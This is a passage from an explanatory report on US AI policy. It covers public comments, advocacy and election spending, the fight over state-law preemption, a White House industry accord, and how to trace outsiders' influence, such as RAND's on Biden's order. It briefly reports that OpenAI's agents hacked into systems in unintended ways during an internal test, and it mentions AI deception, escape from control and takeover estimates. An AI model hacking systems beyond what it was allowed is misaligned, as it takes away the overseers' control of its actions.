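Counting citations can also miss valuable evidence. A developer that describes its own unpublished test results may cite nothing but still give a regulator more information than a page of references would.

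Of the 4,451 citations to research articles, 41.9 percent were to preprints, which are papers released before formal review by other experts. Preprints are normal in computer science and free to read. Peer-reviewed journals or conferences later published 43.5 percent of the distinct preprints that commenters cited, and may publish more. The share of preprints did not differ reliably between types of commenter. An agency that ignored all preprints would miss much of the recent work on AI, but if it relies on them, it has to check their quality itself.

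More than half of 779 commenters cited their own organisation's work at least once, but 38 of them made 54.8 percent of the self-citations. They were 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. Tran and colleagues therefore think the risk of information capture through comments lies with a few organisations that repeatedly submit their own evidence, whatever their sector. Self-citation can be innocent, though, since a specialised group may have produced the only data on a question.

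The researchers also write that businesses cite their own research most often, but the study's figures do not support this. Universities' own work made up 40.3 percent of the research they cited, compared with 15.6 percent for businesses. Businesses do stand out for citing their own preprints, which made up 64.1 percent of their self-citations.

Tran and colleagues treat the civil society groups as honest brokers because they cited many kinds of source, and the businesses as issue advocates because they cited few and relied mostly on websites. This is the least convincing part of the study, because a campaign group can cite forty papers in support of a single ban, and a company can describe three workable options without citing any. The researchers acknowledge that they did not record which options each comment endorsed, so they can't tell whether its evidence widened the range of options.

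### Whether comments change the rules

Tran and colleagues measured what people supply to regulators but say they do not know what effect it has. Many of the dockets they studied have not led to a regulation.

Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026) examines the effect of public comments on federal rules in general. According to Tran and colleagues, Love analysed 854 rules agencies issued between 2017 and 2023. About two thirds of the agencies' citations to public comments came with no change in the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups.

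An agency has a legal reason to cite a comment it rejects. *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments*, in the *Yale Law Journal*, explains that courts have long expected agencies to respond to comments on proposed rules, and that the Supreme Court has more recently described this as a procedural duty. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments to build a record that will stand up in court while keeping their freedom to decide. Agencies may therefore have included some of the citations that Tran and colleagues counted to satisfy a court. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research suggesting that organised interests, too, prepare for later lawsuits by submitting massive comments.

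Other studies report broadly similar results. *DOCKET* (2026) used an AI model to classify 1,000 cases in which a comment matched a provision in a rule. The final rule adopted the commenter's wording in 13.8 percent of cases and addressed the concern in the agency's own words in another 15.8 percent. The agency rejected the suggestion in 35.4 percent, and the rest showed no sign of influence. A human check confirmed 80 percent of the cases of borrowed wording. Agencies borrowed wording more often for provisions they were adding (26.0 percent) than for those they were modifying (10.8 percent), so draft text may be most useful where the agency has not yet written anything.

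*When Will They Listen?*, an older study from the Mercatus Center, reports a higher rate, with agencies making changes on 42 percent of the issues commenters raised about rules with large economic effects. Agencies made changes more than half the time when commenters wanted only clearer language, but significantly less often when they wanted a change in policy.

Even when a text changes after a comment, the comment may not be the reason. *Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) examined individual obligations, such as deadlines and reporting duties, in rules from the Environmental Protection Agency. The agency revised 69.0 percent of the obligations that at least five commenters had addressed, and 51.5 percent of the others. Among obligations within the same rulemaking, the difference was too uncertain to rely on. Most revisions were to obligations that nobody had commented on. The agency may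 have reconsidered these itself, or other agencies may have asked for changes during clearance.

This means commenters may have had less influence than Love's result suggests. About a third of the citations came with a change, but an agency might have made some of those changes anyway.

Analysts can have more influence than these studies suggest. An agency usually publishes a proposed rule after it has made most of its decisions, but OSTP asked for comments on the Action Plan before Ball had a draft. Someone who explained data-centre power to him in March 2025 could affect what he wrote in April. Neither Love's study of final rules nor a comparison of two published drafts would detect such influence.

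### Recasting safety for a reluctant government

At the Paris AI summit in early 2025, Vice President Vance said, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." Analysts who wanted the administration to adopt safety measures had to decide whether to keep using the word "safety" to describe them.

Many of the comments on the Action Plan appealed to the administration's own goals. New America, a think tank, used the phrase "human flourishing" from Trump's order and argued that AI could promote it only if people trusted AI enough to use it, which required safe systems. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Developing an AI Action Plan* covers the risks of artificial general intelligence, AI that could do most of what people can, alongside competition with China and barriers to adoption. IFP reports that some commenters asked for a well-funded "AI Security Institute".

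Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, supports proposals that reduce AI risks and also serve a government's other goals. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone gives three examples. A government that wants growth could fund technologies that also protect against AI risks, such as AI-assisted vaccine development. It could improve its ability to monitor AI, which would help it spot both useful applications and threats. And it could prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, which would also make it better at noticing early signs of more extreme dangers.

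Whittlestone warns against "shoehorning in" safety measures under false pretences. One test is whether an official would still want the measure after hearing all of the analyst's reasons. A bank regulator who learns that an analyst also worries about human extinction can still want better cyber defences. But an official who agreed to a reporting rule because an analyst called it a growth policy might feel cheated on learning the real reason, and would probably trust the next proposal less.

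Ball thinks Republicans need less persuading than this suggests. In November 2024 he argued that the incoming Trump administration might be more receptive to AI safety than a Democratic one. He said that Democrats want to know how a catastrophic risk affects each of their constituencies, such as the teachers' unions, while Republicans respond to large goals and already hold views that fit with concerns about keeping AI under human control. Ball worked for Trump, so he had reason to think well of his own side. Trump later called safety warnings a "hoax", which counts against Ball's argument, though the June order on frontier models gives it some support.

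That order is the best evidence for recasting safety proposals. It gave testers a route to early access under a president who dislikes regulation, which a strict safety bill that never became law would not have done.

The new justification also limits what a measure can do. The order focused on hacking and left out deception, so an analyst who wants testers to look for deception must argue for that separately. A borrowed justification can also stop applying. If analysts defend chip controls only as a way to beat China, they have few arguments left when a president decides that selling chips to China is good for America.

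Tran and colleagues cite Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge, who argue that technical claims about AI safety can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI companies. Recasting a proposal could make this worse, since a government that values innovation above all will tend to choose the version that is least demanding for developers.

Whittlestone suggests two other approaches that analysts can pursue at the same time: trying to make officials or the public care more about safety itself, and preparing stricter measures for when governments are more interested. Both keep the argument for safety in public view. If everyone talked only about competitiveness, officials alarmed by a misbehaving model might find that nobody had designed a way to control it.

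IFP's proposal on federal land combined safety with a goal the government already had. Tim Fist, its director of emerging technology policy, wanted companies to accept conditions, such as cybersecurity guarantees, in return for land for data centres. Ball agreed that security mattered but objected to making the federal government a landlord, because it could later add any conditions it liked to the lease. The administration's order on AI infrastructure emphasized federal land less than Biden's had.

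A smaller version of the idea went ahead anyway in September 2025, when the Energy Department invited proposals for AI data centres on Idaho National Laboratory land and required each one to include a security plan. Such a plan can make a model harder to steal, but it does not require anyone to check how the model behaves.

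## Advocates, companies and political pressure

Officials may never read a well-designed proposal unless someone presses them to use it. Advocacy means pressing officials to adopt or reject a particular measure. Campaign groups, companies, trade associations, rich donors and other politicians all do it. Their methods differ mainly in how many people they have to persuade before an official acts.

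Direct lobbyists ask an official for a specific change, usually through a staffer. They need the staffer to grant a meeting, decide the subject deserves attention, and persuade a boss who has other priorities. The former director of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that closed in 2025, estimated that an average congressional staffer has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI.

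A public campaign works by making politicians expect to lose votes if they do nothing. Opponents of data centres succeeded at this in 2026, when 43 cities voted to restrict data centre development, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. But it is hard for campaigners to control which policy results. A senator who hears that voters dislike AI might respond with tests of frontier models, or with a law on chatbots or electricity bills.

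Officials can see from an open letter who would support a decision. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed one in June 2026 against a proposed freeze on state AI laws. Signing is easy, so a letter's weight depends on who signs. Employees of AI companies published a letter in July 2026. They know the technology well and may risk their careers by criticising it.

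Election spending can change who holds office or frighten current officeholders. Much of it goes through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog group, argued in remarks to WIRED that the largest pro-industry super PAC sought to "intimidate [lawmakers] into not sticking their necks out". The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* repeats the remarks.

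A chief executive with private access can skip most of these steps, as David Sacks did when he called Trump in May. Lau and colleagues report that Jensen Huang of Nvidia built a close relationship with the president and lobbied for months to sell H200 chips to China, and that the administration agreed in December 2025. Companies can also offer a president investment, technical information and their own cooperation, which campaign groups mostly can't. But such a relationship can become a liability. A scandal involving Huang in November 2026 added to a push by members of both parties to put chip restrictions into the annual defence bill.

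Federal law makes registered lobbyists report their spending and the subjects they raised, but a president's phone call with a chief executive need not appear in those reports. Lobbying totals are therefore a poor guide to private access. Meeting records are somewhat better, where they exist. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying in Brussels, found that senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics.

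### Does AI safety have too few advocates?

The Center for AI Policy wanted Congress to license the most advanced AI systems, with independent auditors to evaluate them and emergency powers for the government. It also drafted more modest bills on whistleblowers, cybersecurity and companies' safety planning. Its staff held 406 meetings with congressional staffers in two years before the organization ran out of money.

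A former employee gives several reasons for the center's closure. The center hired too quickly and put some people in the wrong roles, its leaders disagreed about direction, and two founding members left early. The employee also blames funders, who gave less than 3 percent of their AI safety money to advocacy and, in the employee's view, expected far more of advocates than of researchers. People familiar with the funding world told the employee that the center's own failings mattered most, and the employee came to give those failings more weight.

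The center's former director had meanwhile made a broader case for moving money and people from research to advocacy. A 2026 essay, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, takes up the same case. Its author runs CeSIA, a French think tank that does this kind of work, and admits to having a stake in the answer. Put together, their argument has five premises:

1. People already know of measures that would greatly reduce the danger from advanced AI.
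2. Governments have not adopted them mainly because the people in charge have never thought seriously about the danger.
3. Research seldom reaches those people unless someone takes it to them, several times.
4. The field has several researchers for every person who does this.
5. One more advocate would therefore do more good than one more researcher.

The fourth premise has the best evidence. The director used organisations' websites and LinkedIn pages to sort staff into researchers and advocates by job title, splitting the time of managers who did both. He counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers on American AI governance and 55.75 advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for each advocate. He left out technical researchers, government employees and opponents of regulation. He has not published the list, so others would have to repeat the work to check his total.

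Some researchers also brief officials, so counting job titles understates the amount of advocacy. The director adjusted for this by assuming that 200 researchers spend a tenth of their time on advocacy and are half as effective as professional advocates. That would change the figures to roughly 180 researchers and 65 advocates, still nearly three to one.

A lopsided ratio of researchers to advocates doesn't by itself show that the next advocate would be more useful than the next researcher. The director argues that governance research helps by making advocates more effective, so it is less useful when there are few of them. With 56 advocates, a new researcher would have to make each of them about 1.8 percent more effective to match one new advocate of average ability. A researcher who works out which statute would allow mandatory testing might well manage that, but one who writes another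 general paper on AI governance probably wouldn't.

Researchers can also affect policy without an advocate's help, as Dean Ball did by taking his research into the White House with him.

The first premise is true of some measures. Screening orders for synthetic DNA makes it harder for customers to buy the ingredients of a dangerous virus. The idea has had supporters for years and appeared in the Action Plan, but according to the essay, screening remains optional. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, once estimated the risk of an AI takeover at about 45 percent if the world carries on as now and 7 percent under a strong, enforced international agreement. He later raised the lower figure to about 19 percent. These are one person's guesses, and nobody knows how to get the level of cooperation the agreement would need.

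Policy ideas also have to be drafted as bills. The director called worked-out ideas that nobody is promoting "orphaned policies", but he also complained that most governance research doesn't comment on any particular law. His former employee says much of it is several steps away from something a legislator could use. If they are right, the field is short of people who turn research into statutory text, and more meetings with officials would not fix that shortage.

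The essay supports its claim about officials' ignorance partly with a count of public statements. Forty members of Congress, about 7 percent, have publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence, and the author thinks roughly three would push for safety even if it hurt them somewhat politically. The author also searched 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI and found "cyber" in 518 and "takeover" in one. But searching for exact words is a crude test, and a commenter found that about 7 percent of the submissions raised loss-of-control concerns in other words.

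Some people who resist AI safety proposals have considered the subject and disagree. Ball takes the possibility of superintelligence seriously but fears that hasty rules would lock in a bad system run by an incompetent government. Sacks objected to pre-release review after three senior officials had briefed him on it. More meetings would help mainly with officials who have never considered the subject.

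The evidence on persuasion is also less helpful to advocates than the essay suggests. The essay cites research by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted voters' attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, a very small change. The essay concludes from this that officials need to hear the message many times. That may be right, but the result is equally compatible with repeated meetings achieving little. The essay concedes that Mythos may have done more to raise officials' awareness of cyber risk than all the campaign groups combined.

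The center has had some modest successes. Congressional offices accepted its edits to three draft bills, including one that gave a safety office more power, and three sponsors named the center in press releases. The former employee says nobody really knows what the work achieved.

### Do ambitious demands backfire?

Critics of the case for more advocacy reply that making ambitious demands too early uses up goodwill and draws organised opposition. A legislator who has just dismissed a group's licensing scheme as alarmist may be suspicious of its next proposal, even one that would require only incident reports. The former employee accepts that clumsy advocacy can make an issue partisan. The essay's author worries that CeSIA would lose invitations to diplomatic and technical meetings if officials came to see it as a campaign group, and suggests that different organisations take the insider and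 outsider roles.

The opposition is now organised. Leading the Future, a super PAC network that wants light federal regulation, launched in August 2025 with backing from OpenAI's president and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It then spent millions against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) describes the network as following the model of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that had spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. The AI industry had money, a proven method and an interest in avoiding regulation, so it might have built something similar even without campaigners' demands.

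A fairly modest bill in Utah also met fierce opposition. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and allowing whistleblowers to sue. The bill did not require licences or pre-release review, and it cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the state senate. In June, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary with 69.5 percent of the vote, so the White House's opposition did not hurt him much with his party's voters.

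California passed a weaker AI safety law after its governor vetoed a stricter bill. The first bill may have hardened the industry's opposition, or it may have made the second look reasonable, so the case is consistent with both sides' accounts. The argument that advocacy backfires is most persuasive as advice about which demands to make and who should make them. It doesn't show that the industry would have stayed quiet if advocates had said less.

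### The fight over state laws

Opponents of state AI laws have tried for more than a year to get the federal government to override them, which lawyers call preemption. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its president, Matt Schruers, says differing definitions and duties are hardest on small businesses. CCIA also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, nearly all of it through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions.

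The main attempts were these:

| Date | Measure | Effect on state AI laws | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Moratorium in a budget bill | Ban on state AI laws for ten years | The Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| December 2025 | Trump's executive order on state AI laws | Federal lawsuits, and loss of some broadband money for states with "onerous" laws | In force, but it cannot repeal a state law |
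| March 2026 | White House legislative framework | A request to Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Congress has not enacted one |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft | Three-year ban on state laws about developing models | Its sponsors introduced a different bill in July |
| July 2026 | Proposed policy statement by the Federal Trade Commission | State laws give way where they conflict with federal regulation | The commission asked for comments; critics dispute its authority |
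| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Ban on new state duties for developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reports | One of its two sponsors is rewriting it |

After the 99 to 1 vote, removing state rules without replacing them with federal ones had almost no support in the Senate. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan therefore proposed an exchange in the Great American AI Act. Frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish their risk management plans, report safety incidents and submit to independent checks. States could not regulate model development for three years, but could still regulate how people use the models, Akin explains.

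The exchange satisfied few people. The House majority leader, Steve Scalise, wanted broader preemption. The House Democrats' commission on AI refused to support the draft, and a safety group complained that it did too little about "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The 203 state lawmakers predicted in their letter that the industry would "weaponize such a provision in court". They had some reason to worry, because developing a model is hard to separate from using it. A company could argue that a state law requiring safer chatbots for children really regulates how it trains its models.

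The administration had more success with pressure that did not depend on Congress. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the December order as protection against costly and inconsistent state rules. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that a president cannot "eliminate" state laws, and he seems to be right. But the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's AI law, and in May 2026 Colorado replaced it before any court had ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that Butler's group said the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". Colorado may have had other reasons to change the law, but a state facing a lawsuit and a possible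 loss of federal money may change its law even if no court has ruled against it.

The midterm elections then changed the bargaining in Congress. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of her rewritten FRONTIER Act, which would protect stricter state laws through what it calls "floor preemption". The industry would still face different rules in different states, and someone, probably a judge, would have to decide whether a state law with stricter audits but looser incident reporting counts as more protective.

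Obernolte still hoped to pass the summer bill before the new Congress meets on 3 January, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. At a panel on 1 December, Schruers asked for a harmonised national approach, while Butler wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) also reports that Fiefia plans to reintroduce his Utah bill. He would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but he opposes a freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

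Defenders of state laws have therefore won nearly every dispute in Congress, where they only needed to block proposals. They have not secured the federal safety rules that many of them also want.

### From Amodei's essay to the White House accord

Advocacy also came from inside the AI companies. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was advancing much faster than political institutions could respond. He compared those institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. The employees' letter appeared the following month.

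On 12 September he went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating with other countries. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same, and that Musk posted "Dario is right".

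Seventeen days later Amodei was at the White House with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI to sign a one-page accord with Trump. It differs from his essay in important ways:

| What Amodei proposed | What the companies signed |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators embedded in each company | An external auditor or evaluator to assess whether a company's controls work as intended |
| Coordination across the industry on the pace of progress | Regular meetings to agree safety standards and best practices |
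| Cooperation between countries | No commitment |

The accord also asks each company to monitor its models during training and deployment, assign an internal team to check that the monitoring works, and have an independent board committee oversee everything. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) compares the accord to the voluntary commitments that President Biden obtained from a similar group of companies in 2023.

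Trump's June order on frontier models concerns the weeks before a developer shares a model with selected partners, but the accord also covers training. It asks companies to make sure their models do not hack into systems "in unintended ways". OpenAI's agents had done roughly that in July, during an internal test.

Under the clause on auditors, they will assess whether a company's controls work as the company intended, so a company with undemanding controls could pass easily. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no common test method and provides no government-appointed auditor. An evaluator who works inside the company might notice a problem during training that an auditor who visits once a year could miss, and the published commitments don't specify which kind companies must use.

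*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and it is not a law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The question of pace disappeared for fairly obvious reasons. Nvidia sells chips, and developers would need fewer of them if they slowed down. Trump was dismissive of safety warnings. Competitors that agree to slow down also risk breaking antitrust law, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination. A text that had to suit all six companies and the president was unlikely to go much beyond what most of the companies already did.

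Supporters and opponents of AI legislation can both use the accord in their arguments. Companies can say that a law is unnecessary because they already have controls and audits. Mark Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step" that should give people more confidence in the technology. Legislators who want mandatory audits can quote the companies' own statements. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reprints passages in which the companies call these controls and audits "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone" and accept that "it may make sense to codify" them later.

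In October, California enacted a process for validating AI auditors, which could help establish who counts as independent and so may supply part of what the accord lacks. The original FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing new auditing duties on developers, so the fight over preemption may affect how far California can build on that process.

### Money and the 2026 elections

Two super PAC networks fought over AI regulation in the 2026 elections, and the one that wants stricter rules spent more. Public First's backers include Amodei, who gave $1 million. Anthropic itself gave millions to a related nonprofit on condition that none of it went on elections, Sledge reports. NDTV Profit gives these figures for the two networks, with Public First's total coming from the group itself:

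| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Total spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on the Bores primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Leading the Future's success rate looks much better, but it backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won without its help. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost. Its largest spending in those races went to Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost in a state Trump had won by 18 points. Two committees linked to the network spent $4.8 million on her, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's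 anti-regulatory efforts" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

The general election was a weak test of either network because both had mostly withdrawn by then. Sledge found from official filings that they had spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores's race. Only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October.

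Bores lost his primary in June even though Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting him as Leading the Future spent opposing him. The victory cost the winning group donations. OpenAI employees protested so strongly that Greg Brockman, the company's president, withdrew a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future, about three times what it had spent on the race. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again.

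Candidates also didn't always agree with the groups that spent money to support them. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, who then came out in favour of state AI regulation. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails".

Candidates seem to have gained more from voters' dislike of the industry than from its donations. In the NBC exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI will do society more harm than good. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger about data centres with helping Democrats in important races, though the result had many other causes. According to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), Musk spent about $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas and they still lost nearly every statewide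 race, but he and the voters also disagreed about many issues other than AI.

Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, expects members of Congress to fear voters more than pro-AI spending from now on. But voters who object to a nearby data centre may be satisfied if the developer builds it elsewhere, and they may not notice whether their representative supports testing frontier models for deception. Safety advocates still have to connect opposition to data centres with support for such tests.

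They will have more allies in Congress when they try. Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote AI laws in California and Colorado, both won House seats with Public First's help. Lau and colleagues report that in November, more than two dozen House members joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus led by members of both parties. The caucus plans to help write bills and to assess the causes of AI incidents as they happen.

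The industry still has the easier task because it mostly wants to stop or weaken bills. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". The network intends to spend again in 2028, so legislators who sponsor strict bills next year will have both Bores's and Graham's defeats to consider.

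## How to tell whether an outsider changed a policy

Donors, think tanks and companies often claim credit for policies they like, and people who dislike a policy often blame it on them. In a September 2024 letter to the RAND Corporation, Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, accused it of an "outsized role" in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). RAND is a large research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. Part of Cruz's evidence was that the order contained all six recommendations a senior RAND official had made to Congress.

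Groups reason similarly about their own work, but usually make milder claims. In its *Statement on President Trump’s AI Action Plan and Related Executive Orders* (2025), the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, said it was "heartened" to see many issues from its comments on the Action Plan "reflected" in Trump's orders.

When a policy contains a measure that an outside group proposed, we can conclude that the group caused the policy only if the drafters received the proposal, received it before they had settled on the measure themselves, and would otherwise have written a different text. The last condition is the hardest to establish because nobody can read the AI executive order that Biden would have signed without RAND's input.

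A policy can match an outsider's proposal for several other reasons. Many people may have proposed the same thing. Just Security reports that in their comments on the Action Plan, CNAS and Google both asked the government to speed up visas for skilled workers, and CNAS and Anthropic both wanted it to stop chip smuggling to China. With about 10,000 comments, almost any sentence in the plan was likely to match somebody's proposal.

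Officials may also have hired people who already held the view, or cited an expert to justify a decision they had already made. Sometimes the government asks for the advice. In 2024, the consulting firm Gladstone AI published a report on AI dangers that recommended strong safety measures. According to VentureBeat, the State Department had commissioned the report in October 2022 for $250,000. If the department had then followed one of the recommendations, Gladstone might have deserved credit for the details, but the department was worried enough to pay for advice before Gladstone wrote anything.

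An event can also lead people with very different views to support the same measure. Goldman (2026), in *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*, found the administration close to adopting many of Biden's policies. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributes the change to Mythos, the Anthropic model that alarmed the banks. Biden's former advisers probably had little to do with the change, though they could cite the resemblance as evidence of their influence.

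### Process tracing

Political scientists deal with this problem through process tracing. They break a causal claim into steps and look for the evidence each step should have left. In a hoop test, they look for evidence that must exist if the claim is true. If a proper search doesn't find it, the claim fails, but finding it proves little. A "smoking gun" is evidence that would be very unlikely to exist if the claim were false. Finding it comes close to proving the claim, but the claim can be true without it.

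An invented example shows how much the two kinds of evidence differ. Suppose an investigator initially thinks there is a 30 percent chance that RAND caused a particular clause. She also thinks the clause would have a 95 percent chance of resembling RAND's proposals if RAND caused it, and a 60 percent chance if it didn't. By Bayes' rule, finding the resemblance raises her estimate to (0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.60), or about 40 percent. The table applies the same rule to two other kinds of evidence.

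| Evidence | Probability if RAND caused the clause | Probability if it did not | Belief if found | Belief if a thorough search finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clause resembles a RAND proposal | 0.95 | 0.60 | 40% | 5% |
| RAND was in touch with the drafters before they settled the text | 0.98 | 0.50 | 46% | 2% |
| White House drafts lacked the clause until RAND's wording arrived | 0.40 | 0.02 | 90% | 21% |

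The investigator can't treat the rows as independent. A think tank in touch with the drafters may learn what they are planning and then recommend it in public, so contact makes it more likely that the recommendation will resemble the policy, even if the think tank had no influence.

Most published evidence of influence, including meeting counts and the citation study by Tran and colleagues, belongs in the first two rows. The best-documented case in recent AI policy is the change from a 90-day window to a 30-day one in Trump's 2026 order, because David Sacks had asked for a shorter window and both versions are public.

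### RAND and the duty to report

Section 4 of Biden's order made companies tell the government about their largest training runs. It applied to "dual-use foundation models", which the order defined as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's three examples of such risks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception.

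Companies developing or planning to develop such a model had to report on its training, security and red-team test results. Until the Commerce Department set a technical definition, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations.

RAND's known involvement began at least six months before Biden signed the order. Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* in October 2023, about two weeks before the signing. It reported that Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, had circulated a plan in April for Congress to require licences for advanced AI. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. In one email, he asked the recipients to keep the document off the public internet. RAND said this was because it was not yet final.

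Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave RAND $5.5 million that month for research on risks from advanced AI. In May, it added $10 million for biosecurity. RAND said its rules prevent funders from influencing its findings.

Politico published a second article on the subject in December. According to Cruz's letter, a hostile summary, the article reported that Alstott and colleagues had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in Section 4. The letter also says that RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had acknowledged RAND's help days before the signing, and that a spokesperson later described that help as initial recommendations for some provisions. In 2025, Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* quoted a RAND spokesperson as saying that Matheny had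 "no role" in crafting the order. The spokesperson said RAND's researchers had supplied expertise and analysis "in response to requests from policymakers".

RAND therefore passes the hoop test, since it admits it advised the drafters before Biden signed. If Politico's account of the written drafts is right, RAND very likely affected some of the wording. But no public document shows what Section 4 looked like before RAND sent its text. If the White House asked for help, as RAND says, it may already have decided to collect information from developers and wanted RAND's advice on which developers and what information. In that case, RAND would have influenced the design of the duty but not caused its creation.

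Cruz's six matching recommendations are weaker evidence of influence than they seem. Alstott gave that testimony on 19 September 2023, less than six weeks before the signing, and officials had presumably written most of the order by then. He may have recommended some measures to Congress because he knew the White House was already considering them.

The order was also much weaker than the licensing plan Alstott had circulated in April. It only required companies to report, whereas a licence would have let the government refuse permission. Others besides RAND had asked for more oversight too. Sam Altman of OpenAI had urged Congress to license AI developers, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had included licensing in their legislative framework.

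White House drafts and emails could show more clearly whether an outsider changed a policy. Under the Presidential Records Act, the public can't request records from the Biden White House until January 2030, and some confidential advice can stay closed for several years after that.

### Fellows in government offices

Politico's October article was mainly about people whom Open Philanthropy had helped place in government through its funding. In 2022, the foundation had set aside nearly $3 million for what became the first group of fellows at the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that pays technology specialists to work in government and at think tanks. By late 2023, Horizon fellows worked for Blumenthal and for three senators who led on AI legislation under the majority leader, Chuck Schumer. Others worked at the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments and for two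 congressional committees.

Critics saw a conflict of interest because Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows should not draft laws on subjects where their backers might have a financial stake.

The organisations disputed much of this. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active role in screening, training or placing fellows, and that its OpenAI grant funded safety work and was not an investment. Remco Zwetsloot, who ran Horizon, said the programme did not pursue particular policies or select people for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. His account is slightly at odds with an August 2022 Open Philanthropy document, which said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in catastrophic risks, but added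 that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview.

Several congressional offices said their own members or staff directed the work. Senator Todd Young's office said its fellow, a biosecurity specialist, had limited involvement in AI policy. An aide on the Senate Commerce Committee said the committee's fellow had worked mostly on a science and semiconductor law.

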